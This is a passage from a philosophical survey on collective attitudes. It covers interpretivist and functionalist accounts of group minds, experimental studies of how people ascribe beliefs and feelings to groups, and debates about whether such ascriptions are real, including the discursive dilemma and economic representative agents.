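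Kocourek extends this treatment to a loose collective when he considers the claim, made after the Brexit referendum, that Britons wanted to leave the European Union. But he regards this as his weakest case, because anyone can look up how many people voted each way, and those figures describe the country better than the ascription does. He also treats the stance mainly as a useful metaphor, though he leaves readers free to adopt the stronger interpretivist reading. He therefore doesn't commit to the minimal view, which says the ascriptions are literally true.

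Kocourek holds that people ascribe attitudes to a group when they don't know enough about its members, and should stop when they learn more. For example, students might say that a campus committee wants a new café, and then learn that its members are just afraid of the chancellor, who wants one. Learning this would also improve the students' predictions, since the committee might drop the café if the chancellor left. This is awkward for any interpretivist who wants to ascribe attitudes to groups without looking at what goes on inside them.

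### Two committees and a coin

The philosopher David Strohmaier argues that interpretivists cannot correctly ascribe attitudes to a group if they ignore its inner workings. Groups have no physical boundary like a skull, so he first has to say where those inner workings end. He counts what a member does as the group's outward behavior only if it involves something outside the group. For example, putting books on shelves is outward behavior for a library team, but its members' discussion of where the books should go is part of its inner workings.

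He then imagines a philosophy department that fills its committees by drawing five names from an urn, putting them back and drawing again. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five members, like Gilbert's dress code and telephone committees. He stipulates that the committees consist of nothing but these people, so whenever one committee does something outwardly, the other does too.

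If the members send out a text about teaching methods, an observer can tell from the signature which committee meant to send it. But suppose the teaching committee hides alarm clocks in the lecture rooms as a prank on the department. An observer can't tell from the clocks which committee is responsible. An interpretivist can reply that a group's attitudes depend on what it is disposed to do as well as on what it does. If someone threatened to fire the members, they would say it was the teaching committee.

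Strohmaier changes the example to rule out this reply. Under a university rule, each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by forming the intention to do so. At a joint meeting, a member announces that the committees will flip a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. It lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist.

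Questioning the committees before the coin fell would not have revealed what they intended, and they no longer exist to be questioned now. An outsider would have seen the same thing if the coin had landed tails. Yet the people in the room know that each committee intended to end itself, so Strohmaier concludes that the difference between the two possible intentions lies in the committees' inner workings.

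He anticipates four replies:

- **There was only one group.** Strohmaier answers that the committees had different duties and structures, and one thing cannot differ from itself.
- **Nothing settles which committee intended what.** He answers that everyone at the meeting would give the same account of it.
- **The committees had no intentions.** He answers that they were ordinary, rational groups that had produced interpretable speech before the meeting, so a theory that excludes them would leave very few group agents.
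- **The discussion at the meeting was outward behavior.** He answers that interpretivism would then hardly differ from functionalism, because the interpreter would be using the group's inner workings after all.

The claim that nothing settles the matter is more defensible than Strohmaier allows. The members can report how the coin fell, but it doesn't follow that the committees had correspondingly different intentions. These supposed intentions guided no later action, and both committees would have ended either way. Dennett already accepts that some questions about a person's attitudes have no answer. The difficulty with this reply is that people ordinarily let a procedure settle what a committee intends, and this procedure was clear.

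The reply about the meeting is stronger. What people say at a meeting can be interpreted as speech, unlike the firing of a neuron, and Tollefsen herself requires groups to deliberate. An interpreter can treat the deliberation as further behavior to make sense of without becoming a functionalist and claiming that an intention is an internal state with a particular causal role. Strohmaier's case therefore works against interpretivists who consider only outward behavior, including Tollefsen when she sets aside the conversations of Ford's managers, but interpretivism doesn't require that limit.

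Strohmaier's functionalist alternative is also only a sketch. He suggests that whatever realizes an intention might need a causal link to the group's representation of itself, which could depend on which committee the members thought they were speaking for. He concedes that this requirement would need independent support.

### Corver's case for looking inside

Fabian Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, defends a version of interpretivism that does not treat groups as black boxes. He argues that an interpreter's main evidence for a group's attitudes should be the attitudes of the members involved in its internal processes. He is writing about organized groups, and he thinks interpreters cannot ascribe attitudes to them accurately without knowing what these members' attitudes are.

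Suppose Ford cuts the price of its SUVs. It may expect gas prices to stay high, or it may want to clear its stock before a new model arrives. Both explanations fit the price cut, but they support different predictions about what Ford will do next. Someone who knows what the relevant managers think can choose between them at once, while an outside observer may have to wait months.

Corver's claim, unlike Strohmaier's, is about evidence. The managers' attitudes can be the best guide to what Ford believes without being what that belief consists in, just as a doctor may use a blood test to diagnose a disease that is not a state of the blood. Corver's view therefore allows a hiring committee to believe something that none of its members believes, as long as their attitudes help explain how it reached that position.

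This method is much less useful where members' attitudes don't feed into any common process. SCOOP's *New article from Fabian Corver on explaining collective agency*, an announcement from Corver's research program, mentions both corporations and political movements as collectives that people might analyze this way. Some movements have committees and spokespeople whose deliberations an interpreter can study. In a movement without them, knowing what each supporter thinks may support only a summative ascription.

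### Hybrid collectives

Even a complete record of the members' attitudes would not explain how some groups make decisions. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello give the example of an electricity company that handles its customers through an automated system. To find out what the company believes about a customer's balance, one should look at the system, because there may be no employee who knows it. They use the term "hybrid collective intentionality" for cases in which nonhuman parts of a collective help produce its attitudes and actions.

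They use an idealized interpreter, an idea taken from the philosophers David Lewis and Robbie Williams. She knows every physical fact about the collective and its surroundings, including what happens inside it, and can process unlimited information. She represents the relation between those facts and the collective's attitudes, so no actual person needs to interpret anything. This avoids Ritchie's worry about interpreters who disagree. It also resolves the case of the two committees, because the interpreter knows how the coin fell and what the members had agreed it would mean.

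Her difficulty is deciding what counts as the collective's evidence and actions. Brouwer and colleagues imagine Karl, who buys airplanes for an airline and has strong opinions about breakfast cereal. His opinions about cereal don't affect what the airline does, so they are not part of its evidence, though those of the head of in-flight catering may be. They also imagine that Uber installs sensors that signal when it rains, so that it can raise prices when more people want rides. A rain sensor is not an agent and probably has no beliefs, but its signal is part of Uber's evidence. If a company hires an outside lawyer to handle its disputes, the positions the lawyer takes on its behalf can be the company's positions, even though nobody who works there understands them.

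The interpreter solves this problem by considering possible structures for the collective. A structure, in this sense, is a rule that says which physical states count as the collective's evidence and which count as its intentions. For each structure, she looks for the beliefs and desires that would make the resulting behavior most rational. If P stands for the collective's degrees of belief and U for how much it values each outcome, a perfectly rational collective with evidence E chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

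Σ P(w | E) U(a, w),

where the sum covers every way w that the world might be. The interpreter chooses the structure, the beliefs and the desires together, and prefers the combination that makes the collective most rational, other things being equal.

This would let her make almost any collection of people look rational by choosing a structure that ignores whatever doesn't fit. McGregor, timorl and Virgo's result that every system admits some optimal interpretation suggests that rationality rules out little by itself. Brouwer and colleagues also count simplicity and unification among the marks of a good interpretation, and excluding contrived structures depends mostly on these two criteria. They say that an airport's security operation is plausibly an agent but that the airport as a whole, with its passengers, shops and airlines, is not. They present this as a plausible judgment and do not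 derive it from the theory.

### The crowd at the gate

Whether the crowd outside the stadium has beliefs and desires depends on the version of interpretivism. On the minimal view, it wants to get in and believes that the gate is open when the light is green. It probably doesn't meet Dennett's standard, because one desire and one belief support few predictions, and a rule that mentions neither describes its behavior over a short period more briefly.

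Tollefsen's conditions exclude the crowd, no matter how well the intentional stance predicts its behavior. The crowd hasn't deliberated about its chant of "open the gate", though the chant might look like interpretable speech. Nobody has the authority to withdraw it, and people who stay silent aren't breaking any commitment made on their behalf. Humanity fails for similar reasons, even if, as Strohmaier suggests, an observer could roughly predict its behavior by ascribing to it an intention to warm the planet. If the fans elected marshals to negotiate with the stadium, the marshals and those who had agreed to follow them might meet the conditions, but as an organized group rather than a crowd.

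Corver's argument doesn't extend to the crowd, because the crowd has no internal decision process for an interpreter to examine. Asking the fans would show that most want to get in, which supports only a summative ascription. A functionalist would need to find states of the crowd as a whole that play the roles of belief and desire. Such states are possible, since fans influence one another, but the crowd's movement when the light turns green doesn't show that they exist.

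The hybrid account leaves open whether the crowd is an agent. Brouwer and colleagues define an agent as anything that responds to evidence more or less rationally in light of its aims, and they don't require self-awareness or any particular decision procedure. The crowd would count if the best overall interpretation of what happens at the gate treated it as a single agent, but an interpreter who knows what every fan sees and wants can already explain why each of them moves. A market is a stronger candidate, because the exchange's computers combine many traders' orders into a price that none of them chose. But the interpreter would still have to find something the market does with that price beyond what the traders do with it.

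## When people attribute minds to groups

Tollefsen's argument relies on the fact that people commonly explain and predict what groups do by ascribing attitudes to them. People disagree about how seriously to take these ascriptions. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that corporations may spend freely on political campaigns, Justice John Paul Stevens objected in his dissent that corporations have no beliefs or desires. Psychologists and experimental philosophers, who use surveys to study how ordinary people think about philosophical questions, have tried to find out which groups people credit with minds and whether they mean it literally.

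### Seeing separate people as one thing

In 1958, the psychologist Donald Campbell asked whether a social group is as real as a physical object. A group has no visible boundary like a person's skin, so observers need some other way to decide whether they are looking at one thing or many. Campbell introduced the term entitativity for the degree to which people perceive a collection of persons as one thing. He drew the cues for this perception from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people see separate elements as wholes. The main cues are similarity, proximity and common fate, which means that the same things happen to all the parts, as when a teacup's handle goes wherever the cup goes. Campbell also listed good form, as when the parts make up a closed or regular figure.

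The fans outside the stadium stand close together, many wear the same colors, and they surge forward together when the light turns green. A crowd can therefore look like a unit even though it has no way to make decisions. Campbell's cues might be evidence that such a group really is one thing, or might only explain why it looks like one.

Lickel and colleagues (2000), in *Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity*, had people in the United States and Poland rate 40 groups on entitativity and on eight other properties, such as size, duration and how similar the members were. The participants also sorted the groups by similarity. In both countries, the groups fell into four types: intimacy groups such as families, task groups such as people working together on a job, social categories such as women, and loose associations such as people waiting at a bus stop. Participants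 rated loose associations lowest in entitativity, and tended to give higher ratings to groups whose members interacted, resembled one another, had common goals and cared about belonging.

This ranking doesn't match the distinction between organized groups and loose collectives. A few close friends may have no procedure for making decisions, yet people see them as much more of a unit than strangers at a bus stop. The importance of some cues also varies by culture. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, similarity in personal traits is more closely linked to entitativity for Americans than for Japanese people, while shared goals and outcomes are more closely linked to it for Japanese people.

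Coordinated movement can lead people to see goals as well as unity. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a flap that opened like a door. Nearly everyone described it as a story about characters who chased, fought or hid from one another. In 1999, Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres adapted the experiment by replacing each figure with a cluster of small shapes. Viewers also described the clusters as having purposes when the clusters' movements followed the structure of the original story.

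### Beliefs without feelings

People find it more natural to say that a company believes or wants something than that it feels joy or pain. In a 2008 study, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an invented company, the Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* reports that sentences in which Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or decided something had average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6, while those in which it had experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think companies can have beliefs and intentions but not phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt side of mental life.

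Knobe and Prinz also asked whether a chair that a sorceress had enchanted could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6, against 1.8 for Acme, so people don't seem to reserve feelings for things with humanlike bodies. They suggested that people may instead be unwilling to ascribe feelings to an agent made up of other agents.

Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation is that companies can't do the things people associate with joy or depression, such as laughing or losing sleep. They had 22 students rate sentences about Acme's behavior. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" averaged 6.2, while "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. The students also found it odd to say that Acme had insomnia (2.0). If people think of depression partly in terms of symptoms like insomnia, they will find it odd to call a company depressed, whatever they think about consciousness.

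Knobe and Prinz had another piece of evidence, which was that people accepted that Acme "regrets its recent decision" but not that it "is feeling regret". Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first phrase says what the regret is about. They gave 51 students the reverse pairing, in which only the sentences with "feeling" said what the emotion was about. The two studies together cover all the combinations, though with different participants:

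| Sentence about Acme | Says what the emotion is about | Doesn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, without "feeling" | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Regret, with "feeling" | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Upset, without "feeling" | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Upset, with "feeling" | 3.9 | 1.9 |

In every row, people preferred the sentence that said what the emotion was about. The table also suggests that adding "feeling" makes a sentence sound stranger, but comparisons between the two studies are rough, and "Acme Corporation regrets" sounds unfinished anyway. The philosopher Adam Arico later tested all four combinations in a single study, using sentences about McDonald's and a man called Donald. According to Reuter in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Arico found that saying what the emotion was about made a large difference and that adding "feeling" made none.

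The sentences about beliefs and desires matter more to interpretivists, and for those the original result held up. The 51 students also rated Knobe and Prinz's ten sentences, and those about believing, wanting and similar states averaged between 5.6 and 6.5. But a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. The 22 students who rated sentences about Acme's behavior gave "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" an average of 6.7, although another firm's workers might be doing all the building.

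The philosophers Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian compared Americans with people in Hong Kong in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010). The title refers to an objection to functionalism by the philosopher Ned Block. Functionalism seems to imply that if the citizens of China organized themselves to copy the workings of a mind, the nation itself would have mental states, which Block thought absurd. Participants in both places were more reluctant to ascribe feelings to groups than to individuals, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. Huebner and colleagues concluded that the intuition against collective consciousness is partly specific to certain cultures. They also cite research by the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima, who found that Westerners, unlike East Asians, saw individuals as more unified agents than groups. Philosophers who reject group minds because they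 offend common sense may therefore be relying on an intuition that people in other cultures share less strongly.

### The company or its staff

In an article for Scientific American, Knobe gave the example sentence that Microsoft "believes Google is one of its main competitors". Someone who accepts this sentence might mean only that people at Microsoft believe it. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally understand such sentences to be about various members of the group, which is close to the summative reading. They asked participants to replace a group's name with a pronoun. Reuter reports that participants tended to choose a plural pronoun when the sentence ascribed a mental state, and that it made no difference whether the state was more like a belief or a feeling. This evidence is indirect, since English speakers often call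 a company "they" when they mean the company itself.

Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested the summative interpretation more directly. They gave eight short stories to 116 students and faculty at Yale. In one, the members of an organization that opposes the death penalty discover that they share an interest in American history and set up a historical society with exactly the same members. In another, some members of a community association want to play punk at an event and can't stand classical music, while others want classical and dislike punk, so the association settles on classic rock.

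Each participant answered only one kind of question: whether the group had the attitude, whether each member had it, or whether any member had it. In stories like the one about the historical society, participants ascribed an attitude to the members but were much less willing to ascribe it to the group. In stories like the one about classic rock, they ascribed a preference or some knowledge to the group but not to any member. Their answers fit what philosophers say about Gilbert's two committees and the hiring committee that chose Caleb.

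So at least sometimes, people who ascribe an attitude to a group don't mean that its members share it. At other times they do seem to be talking about the members. Jenkins and colleagues mention earlier research in which people agreed that a fraternity "got drunk" if each member got drunk in his role as a member. The stories also described organized groups that had projects or had to make choices, so it doesn't follow that people would ascribe to a crowd, or to humanity, an attitude that nobody in it has.

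Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, used a different method and also concluded that people ascribe intentions to groups themselves. Knobe had found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally if it was harmful than if it was beneficial. Michael and Szigeti found the same asymmetry in judgments about groups, even when people were judging the group as a whole rather than its individual members.

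In their second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read about the attitudes of groups and individuals. The participants also predicted what groups and individuals would do, in a task that didn't mention mental states. The brain regions that people use to think about other minds, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction, were about as active for groups as for individuals. This suggests that people understand groups and individuals in much the same way, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. We can't infer much from it about whether groups have minds, since the same regions would presumably be active in someone reading about a character in a novel.

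### Less mind for the members

When people credit a group with more of a mind, they tend to credit its members with less. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported this trade-off in 2012 after four small online studies. They first asked 24 people about 20 groups, ranging from blondes and Facebook users to the US Marine Corps and McDonald's. The participants rated how much each group had a mind of its own, meaning that it could make plans, have intentions and think for itself. They then rated the average member's mind in the same way, along with the group's cohesion. Ratings of group mind correlated at −0.60 with ratings of member mind and at 0.87 with ratings of cohesion.

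When 18 people rated 20 groups, the more mind they attributed to a group, the less they tended to attribute to its members (r = −0.71). Groups that seemed to have more of a mind also seemed more responsible for their actions. Participants held the members of those groups more responsible for the group's actions too, even though they thought those members had less of a mind.

Waytz and Young then varied cohesion while keeping the groups the same. They told 62 people about twelve student clubs, eight of which they described differently to different participants. In one version, the members of the drama club all came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, lived in the same house and had recently performed together. In another, they came from around the world, lived all over the city and had performed in separate casts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for group mind was 4.48 for highly cohesive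 clubs, 3.59 for moderately cohesive ones and 3.15 for the least cohesive. The ratings for the members' minds rose as cohesion fell, averaging 5.43, 5.89 and 6.05.

In the last study, 25 people watched animations of two schools of fish. In one, the fish were the same size and swam in a coordinated way. In the other, they differed in size and swam independently. The coordinated school scored higher for group mind (4.72, against 3.36 for the independent school), but its average fish scored lower for individual mind (2.52, against 5.16).

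The descriptions of the clubs mentioned Campbell's cues but not how the clubs made decisions. Living in one house might help people act together, but coming from the same town is weak evidence that their club can make plans. People seem to use cohesion as a shortcut, which will sometimes mislead them. A company with offices in 30 countries may have much better procedures for making and carrying out plans than a drama club whose members share a house.

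Waytz and Young considered several explanations for why people ascribe less mind to a group's members when they ascribe more to the group. Cohesion might affect the two judgments separately, because similar members seem single-minded as a group but less independent as individuals. People might have only a limited amount of mind to ascribe. Or they might stop looking for other minds once they have found one that explains what happened. Research on what groups and their members can actually do has found either no relation between the two or a positive one, so Waytz and Young thought the trade-off might be a mistake.

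These judgments also depend on wording. In 2017, the psychologists Erin Cooley, Kurt Gray and colleagues found that participants ascribed more mind to "people in a group" than to "a group of people". The two phrases can describe the same people, so the difference must come from how participants thought about them.

### What ordinary talk is evidence for

The way people talk about groups arguably carries some authority, because words mean what speakers use them to mean. If people seriously and literally say that companies have beliefs, then perhaps whatever companies have counts as belief. But the experiments don't reveal one settled usage. People sometimes mean the group and sometimes its members, and a sentence they find natural may still be a figure of speech. Huebner and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of group minds, grant that people's tendency to ascribe mental states to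 groups doesn't show that groups have them. They suggest that people may simply be applying their ability to understand other minds too broadly.

Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film readily saw intentions in the triangles, but the triangles had none. If something had beliefs whenever people readily ascribed them to it, the triangles would have beliefs, and so would Bloom and Veres's clusters and the animated fish. Any argument that infers group minds directly from the way people talk would also imply that these things have minds.

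An interpretivist can reply that Dennett's test is how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior, not how many people are inclined to adopt it. The triangles fail this test. Someone who thinks that the large triangle wants to catch the small one may guess its next move, but only because Heider and Simmel arranged the film to look like a chase. If an editor drew a wall across its path, the triangle would pass straight through it. Anyone who has seen the film once can also predict every later showing without mentioning what the triangles want. Ford, by contrast, would change its plans if the government banned its best-selling truck, and an observer could predict a good deal about the new plans.

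The reply takes away most of the support interpretivists might have hoped to get from these experiments, which measured what participants were willing to say about groups and what happened in the participants' brains. Jenkins and colleagues asked participants to predict what groups would do in order to study how people make such predictions, not how often the predictions come true. As with Tollefsen's Ford example, we still lack a comparison between such predictions and those of forecasters who use only a company's past behavior.

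Even without that comparison, the practice is weak evidence that the stance works, because people may give up ways of thinking that keep failing. This is most plausible for groups that people deal with often. A supplier who misjudges what a supermarket chain wants will lose the contract and may think differently next time. Roelofs describes explanation by collective beliefs and desires as a major boon where it fits and a source of "unproductive metaphors" where it doesn't. The supplier has a chance to learn where it fits. Someone who says that humanity doesn't care about the future gets no such correction, and could keep saying it whether or not it predicts anything.

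## Whether group attitudes are real or a convenient way of speaking

Someone can agree that people predict Ford's behavior by ascribing beliefs to it and still deny that Ford believes anything. Critics of group minds make three claims about such ascriptions. Some say they are metaphors, and that a commentator who calls the bond market nervous means it no more literally than a sailor who calls the sea angry. Others say they are useful but false. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, gives the example of scholars who model a country as wanting to cut its defense spending if its rival does the same, usually without thinking that the country is really an agent. Still others say the ascriptions are true but add nothing to the facts about members. The people in Searle's park, for example, did want to stay dry, simply because each of them did.

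Quinton held the first claim and something close to the last, since he thought group talk was a metaphor that indirectly described the members. The middle claim is the hardest for interpretivists to accept, because they hold that an ascription is true if it predicts well enough. In *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states*, Leffler (2023) rejects group minds but writes that it is becoming the received view that corporations have their own mental states, irreducible to those of their members.

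### The car and its driver

The philosopher Marvin Backes argued in 2021 that Tollefsen's argument fails even for people sympathetic to interpretivism. His first objection, the Target Challenge, begins with a motorist following another car. She can predict that it will stop at red lights and slow down in heavy traffic. Nobody concludes that the car has beliefs, because she is really predicting its driver. Backes generalizes that if one system is responsible for what another does, anyone who successfully predicts the second is really predicting the first. Senior officers decide when the Navy fires, and executives decide what Ford charges, so on his view observers are really predicting them.

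This principle would explain why Stich's Martian-controlled puppets are not believers. But a group's members are part of the group, whereas a driver is not part of the car. A woman's neurons are also responsible for what she does, and nobody thinks her friends are only predicting her neurons. Backes could reply that neurons, unlike officers, have no beliefs of their own. That reply works well when some officer or executive fully holds the relevant attitudes, as the driver does, but less well for the committee that chose Caleb, since none of its members thought he was the best candidate.

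The second objection, the Predictive Power Challenge, is meant to work even if observers apply the intentional stance to the group itself. Backes thinks the stance fails for groups for the same reason it fails for Dennett's lectern, because it gives observers no predictions they didn't already have. To predict a group reliably, an observer has to assume something about what its members believe and want, and ascribing attitudes to the group as well doesn't improve her predictions.

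Backes considers a navy whose rules of engagement require it to fire on a certain ship, although no officer personally thinks the navy should. He argues that the officers' commitment to following the rules is enough to predict that the navy will fire, so the prediction doesn't require attributing to the navy a belief that its officers lack.

Full knowledge of the members is enough only for an observer who also knows the rules. A more general problem is that the same objection could be raised against ascribing beliefs to people. Dennett's Martians can predict what a stockbroker will do from his particles, without ascribing beliefs to him. Dennett replied that they would still miss what the many ways of placing the same order have in common. If that reply works for stockbrokers, Backes has to show both that someone with full knowledge of the members could do without the group's attitudes and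 that they would miss nothing by doing so.

The Navy and Ford both have leaders, but Backes thinks his objections also apply to groups without them, such as an egalitarian collective that decides by consensus. If observers know little about the members' goals, they often can't predict what the group will do, and interpretivism then gives them no reason to ascribe beliefs to it. If they know a lot, they may be able to predict what the group will do, but perhaps only by predicting what its members will do.

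The first half of this dilemma is less convincing for large populations. A railway planner can estimate how many people will travel next Monday without knowing anything about them individually. But she would probably rely on last Monday's figures, which she can do without ascribing beliefs or desires to the passengers as a body.

### Belief or acceptance

Backes's third objection allows that groups have mental states but questions whether any of them are beliefs. People can accept a claim as a basis for reasoning or action without believing it. Philosophers who draw this distinction variously say that belief involves a feeling that something is true, that it responds only to evidence, or that people can't believe things at will. Organizations often seem to choose their positions with their own interests in mind.

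Someone who wants to go to the bank would turn left at the corner whether she believed that the bank was on the left or merely accepted it. Ford would likewise discount its large vehicles whether it believed or merely accepted that demand was falling. Backes suggests that interpretivists could say that a predictable system either believes or accepts things, which leaves open whether groups ever believe anything.

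A single statement or action can't show whether a person or group believes a claim or merely accepts it, but a longer record often can. A lawyer who accepts in court that her client is honest may still refuse to lend him money. A company that uses an optimistic sales forecast in its press releases while quietly cutting production isn't acting as if it believes the forecast. If no such difference would ever show up, an interpretivist can deny that there is any further fact about which attitude the group has. Tollefsen has proposed the more drastic reply that accepting something involves believing it to some degree. Backes objects that people often accept claims just for the sake of argument.

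The objection that groups merely accept claims, rather than believe them, has less force against loose collectives, though this does little to show that such collectives have beliefs. A committee can accept a claim by voting for it, but a crowd has no way of adopting one, so the critic would need another account of what people ascribe to crowds.

### Pettit's case against fictions

Pettit (2014) defends realism about group agents against three opposing views in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. On the expressive view, talk of group agents is metaphorical. On the pragmatic view, the agency belongs to whichever individuals act for the group. On the theoretical view, a theory of the social world does not need group agents. According to Moen, Pettit traces the pragmatic view to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a group can speak only through a representative, and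 that when the representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as the voice of all.

Pettit objects that the views of a majority may not be coherent. On the board that was deciding whether to build a plant, Ana accepts both reasons for building, Ben accepts only the one about demand, and Cara accepts only the one about timing. Each reason has majority support, but Ben and Cara, who are also a majority, think that building would be a mistake. A board that followed the majority on every question would therefore be inconsistent, even though none of its members is.

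To stay consistent, the board has to overrule a majority on at least one question, either by a fixed rule or by discussing the matter until some members change their votes. Pettit concludes that the resulting position is the board's own, because nobody can infer it from the members' opinions. He and List proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent positions for every combination of individually consistent opinions if it gives members equal weight and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

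Pettit relies on Dennett's test to argue against the theoretical view. If a group passes the test, it is an agent and the account is not fictional.

This defense covers relatively few groups. As Moen reports, Pettit accepts that people speak metaphorically when they treat the bond market or the electorate as an agent. List and Pettit require a group agent to have consistent attitudes, to form beliefs that fit the evidence and to act on its attitudes. They don't count people as a group agent merely because each acts on expectations about what the others will do. Moen adds that, on this account, a group under a dictator isn't an agent in its own right because its attitudes are just the dictator's, and the same goes for a group that strictly follows a majority.

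### Members who vote strategically

Moen agrees that majorities can be inconsistent but denies that the group controls what happens next. Someone has to decide what the board votes on. If Ben sets the agenda and wants to stop the plant, he can put only the final decision to a vote, and the board will reject the plant two to one. If he cares more about getting the board to agree that demand will rise, he can have it vote on the two reasons, and the plant will go ahead. Moen argues that in both cases observers can explain the outcome by what Ben wanted.

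Members who don't control the agenda can still misrepresent their opinions, as Ben did when he voted against the claim that demand would rise. Moen argues that the members' priorities, rather than the procedure, determine the outcome. Suppose Ben and Cara both want above all to stop the plant. If the board votes on the reasons, each of them votes against the reason they accept, and the board rejects the plant. If it votes on the decision, they can stop the plant by voting honestly.

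Now suppose that each of them cares most about getting the board to endorse the reason they accept. They vote honestly on the reasons, and the board builds. If the vote is on the decision, they support the plant, because a board that rejected it would also have to reject at least one of the reasons. The procedure makes no difference in either case, but it does if Ben and Cara have different priorities:

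| Priorities | Board votes on the reasons | Board votes on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to stop the plant | Not built | Not built |
| Both want their reason endorsed | Built | Built |
| Ben wants to stop the plant, Cara wants her reason endorsed | Not built | Built |

In the last row, Ben can defeat the claim about demand with Cara's honest help, but he can't win a vote on the decision once Cara sides with Ana. An observer therefore needs to know the procedure as well as the members' priorities. Moen treats the procedure as part of the members' environment. But it is also the feature of the board that Pettit's argument depends on, and it can stay the same when the members leave.

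Moen's other argument uses the example of a political party with a false belief. Every member believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two-thirds of them oppose policies to reduce emissions. To let the party oppose those policies consistently, they vote that the gases do not cause warming. An observer who expected the party to believe what the evidence shows would be wrong, and Moen holds that only someone who looks at the members can explain why.

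But the observer could also ascribe to the party a desire to avoid the policies, and predict that it would deny the science for that reason. People reason this way about individuals, as Moen does when he describes a woman called Linda who rejects the evidence because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. He points out that Linda, unlike the party, doesn't contain smaller agents with strategies of their own. For the same reason, he rejects List and Pettit's comparison of a group's members to a person's neurons. The difference affects how the denial comes about, but it doesn't make the party harder to predict than Linda.

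List and Pettit suggest that groups can encourage honesty, for instance by getting members to care more about the reasons than the result. Moen thinks this works only under idealized conditions. He concludes only that the intentional stance is less reliable for groups than for individuals, not that it never works for groups, and he doesn't measure the difference.

### Patterns that outlast the members

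The best reply to Backes and Moen is that a group can keep behaving the same way while its members change. Suppose a navy replaces all its officers over 20 years but always treats ships that ignore its warnings as hostile. An observer who ascribed a belief to the navy could keep relying on it, instead of having to learn the personal opinions of each new officer. Philosophers call a state multiply realizable if different underlying arrangements can produce it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, appeals to multiple realizability to argue that preferences defined by behavior can explain what agents do.

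Turnover alone isn't enough to give something beliefs, though. A taxi with three drivers a day stops at red lights whoever is driving, but it has no beliefs. An observer can predict that it will stop without knowing who the driver is, because almost any driver will see the light and want to avoid a crash. A description of a typical driver is enough for the prediction, so ascribing attitudes to the taxi would add nothing.

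The reply is stronger when different combinations of members' attitudes lead a group to do the same thing. Each of the board's three members can accept both reasons for building, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives 64 possible combinations. If the members vote honestly on the reasons, 16 of these lead the board to build. In six of the 16, most members think that building would be a mistake, so an observer who knew only the majority's view on building would predict the wrong decision. The ascription "the board believes that demand will rise and that the plant can be ready" covers all 16. Someone who knew every member's opinions and the voting rule could also predict the decision, but would need a longer description to say what the 16 cases have in common.

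### Economic agents that are not people

Economists often describe patterns in total behavior without asking which individual attitudes lie behind them. Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, argues that Dennett's intentional stance provides the best defense of this practice. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference* (2025), he applies the argument to the core method of mainstream microeconomics. In *The Economic Agent* (2012), Ross treats an economic agent as whatever economists assign a utility function to, and a utility function represents a consistent ranking of options. For example, an agent that gives up one option to get another will not later pay the same price to reverse the exchange. Ross does not equate economic agents with people, partly because people's rankings change over their lives.

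Development economists treat households as agents. Much macroeconomics since the 1970s has modeled a country's whole population as a representative agent, a single imagined decision-maker whose choices would match the population's total behavior. Ross traces this indifference to individuals to the economist Paul Samuelson, who tried to derive preferences from total demand and took no professional interest in whether individual psychology kept those preferences stable.

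Total demand can look like the work of a rational chooser even when the individuals have no preferences at all. Suppose that 10,000 shoppers have $10 each to spend on coffee and tea, and that each divides the money at random, with every split equally likely. On average they spend $5 on coffee, whatever it costs. If the price rises from $1 to $2 a cup, sales fall from about 50,000 cups to 25,000. The shoppers together behave like one buyer whose utility from *c* cups of coffee and *t* cups of tea is

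U = c × t,

because a buyer with that utility function always spends half her money on each.

Here Backes's objections seem to fail. None of the shoppers has the preferences the economist ascribes to the population, and asking them what they preferred would tell an observer nothing useful. But the observer can make the same predictions without ascribing preferences, by using the rule that half the money is spent on coffee. It would also be strange to conclude that the shoppers as a group value coffee and tea equally, when their spending is the result of chance.

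Ross doesn't infer that a country has a mind. In *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology* (2022), he mentions the "obvious ontological absurdity" of the representative agent, though he thinks philosophers who criticize it often misunderstand what economists use it for. He also holds that economists should judge welfare by how particular people fare, whatever they model as an agent.

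### Collectives with neither leaders nor procedures

The crowd outside the stadium has no officers or executives, but Backes can still say that observers are predicting what the fans will do. The typical fan wants to get in and can see the light, which is enough to predict the crowd's behavior even as some fans leave and others arrive. A description of a typical driver is likewise enough to predict what the taxi will do. Pettit's defense doesn't cover the crowd either, because it depends on a group having some way to correct its own inconsistencies.

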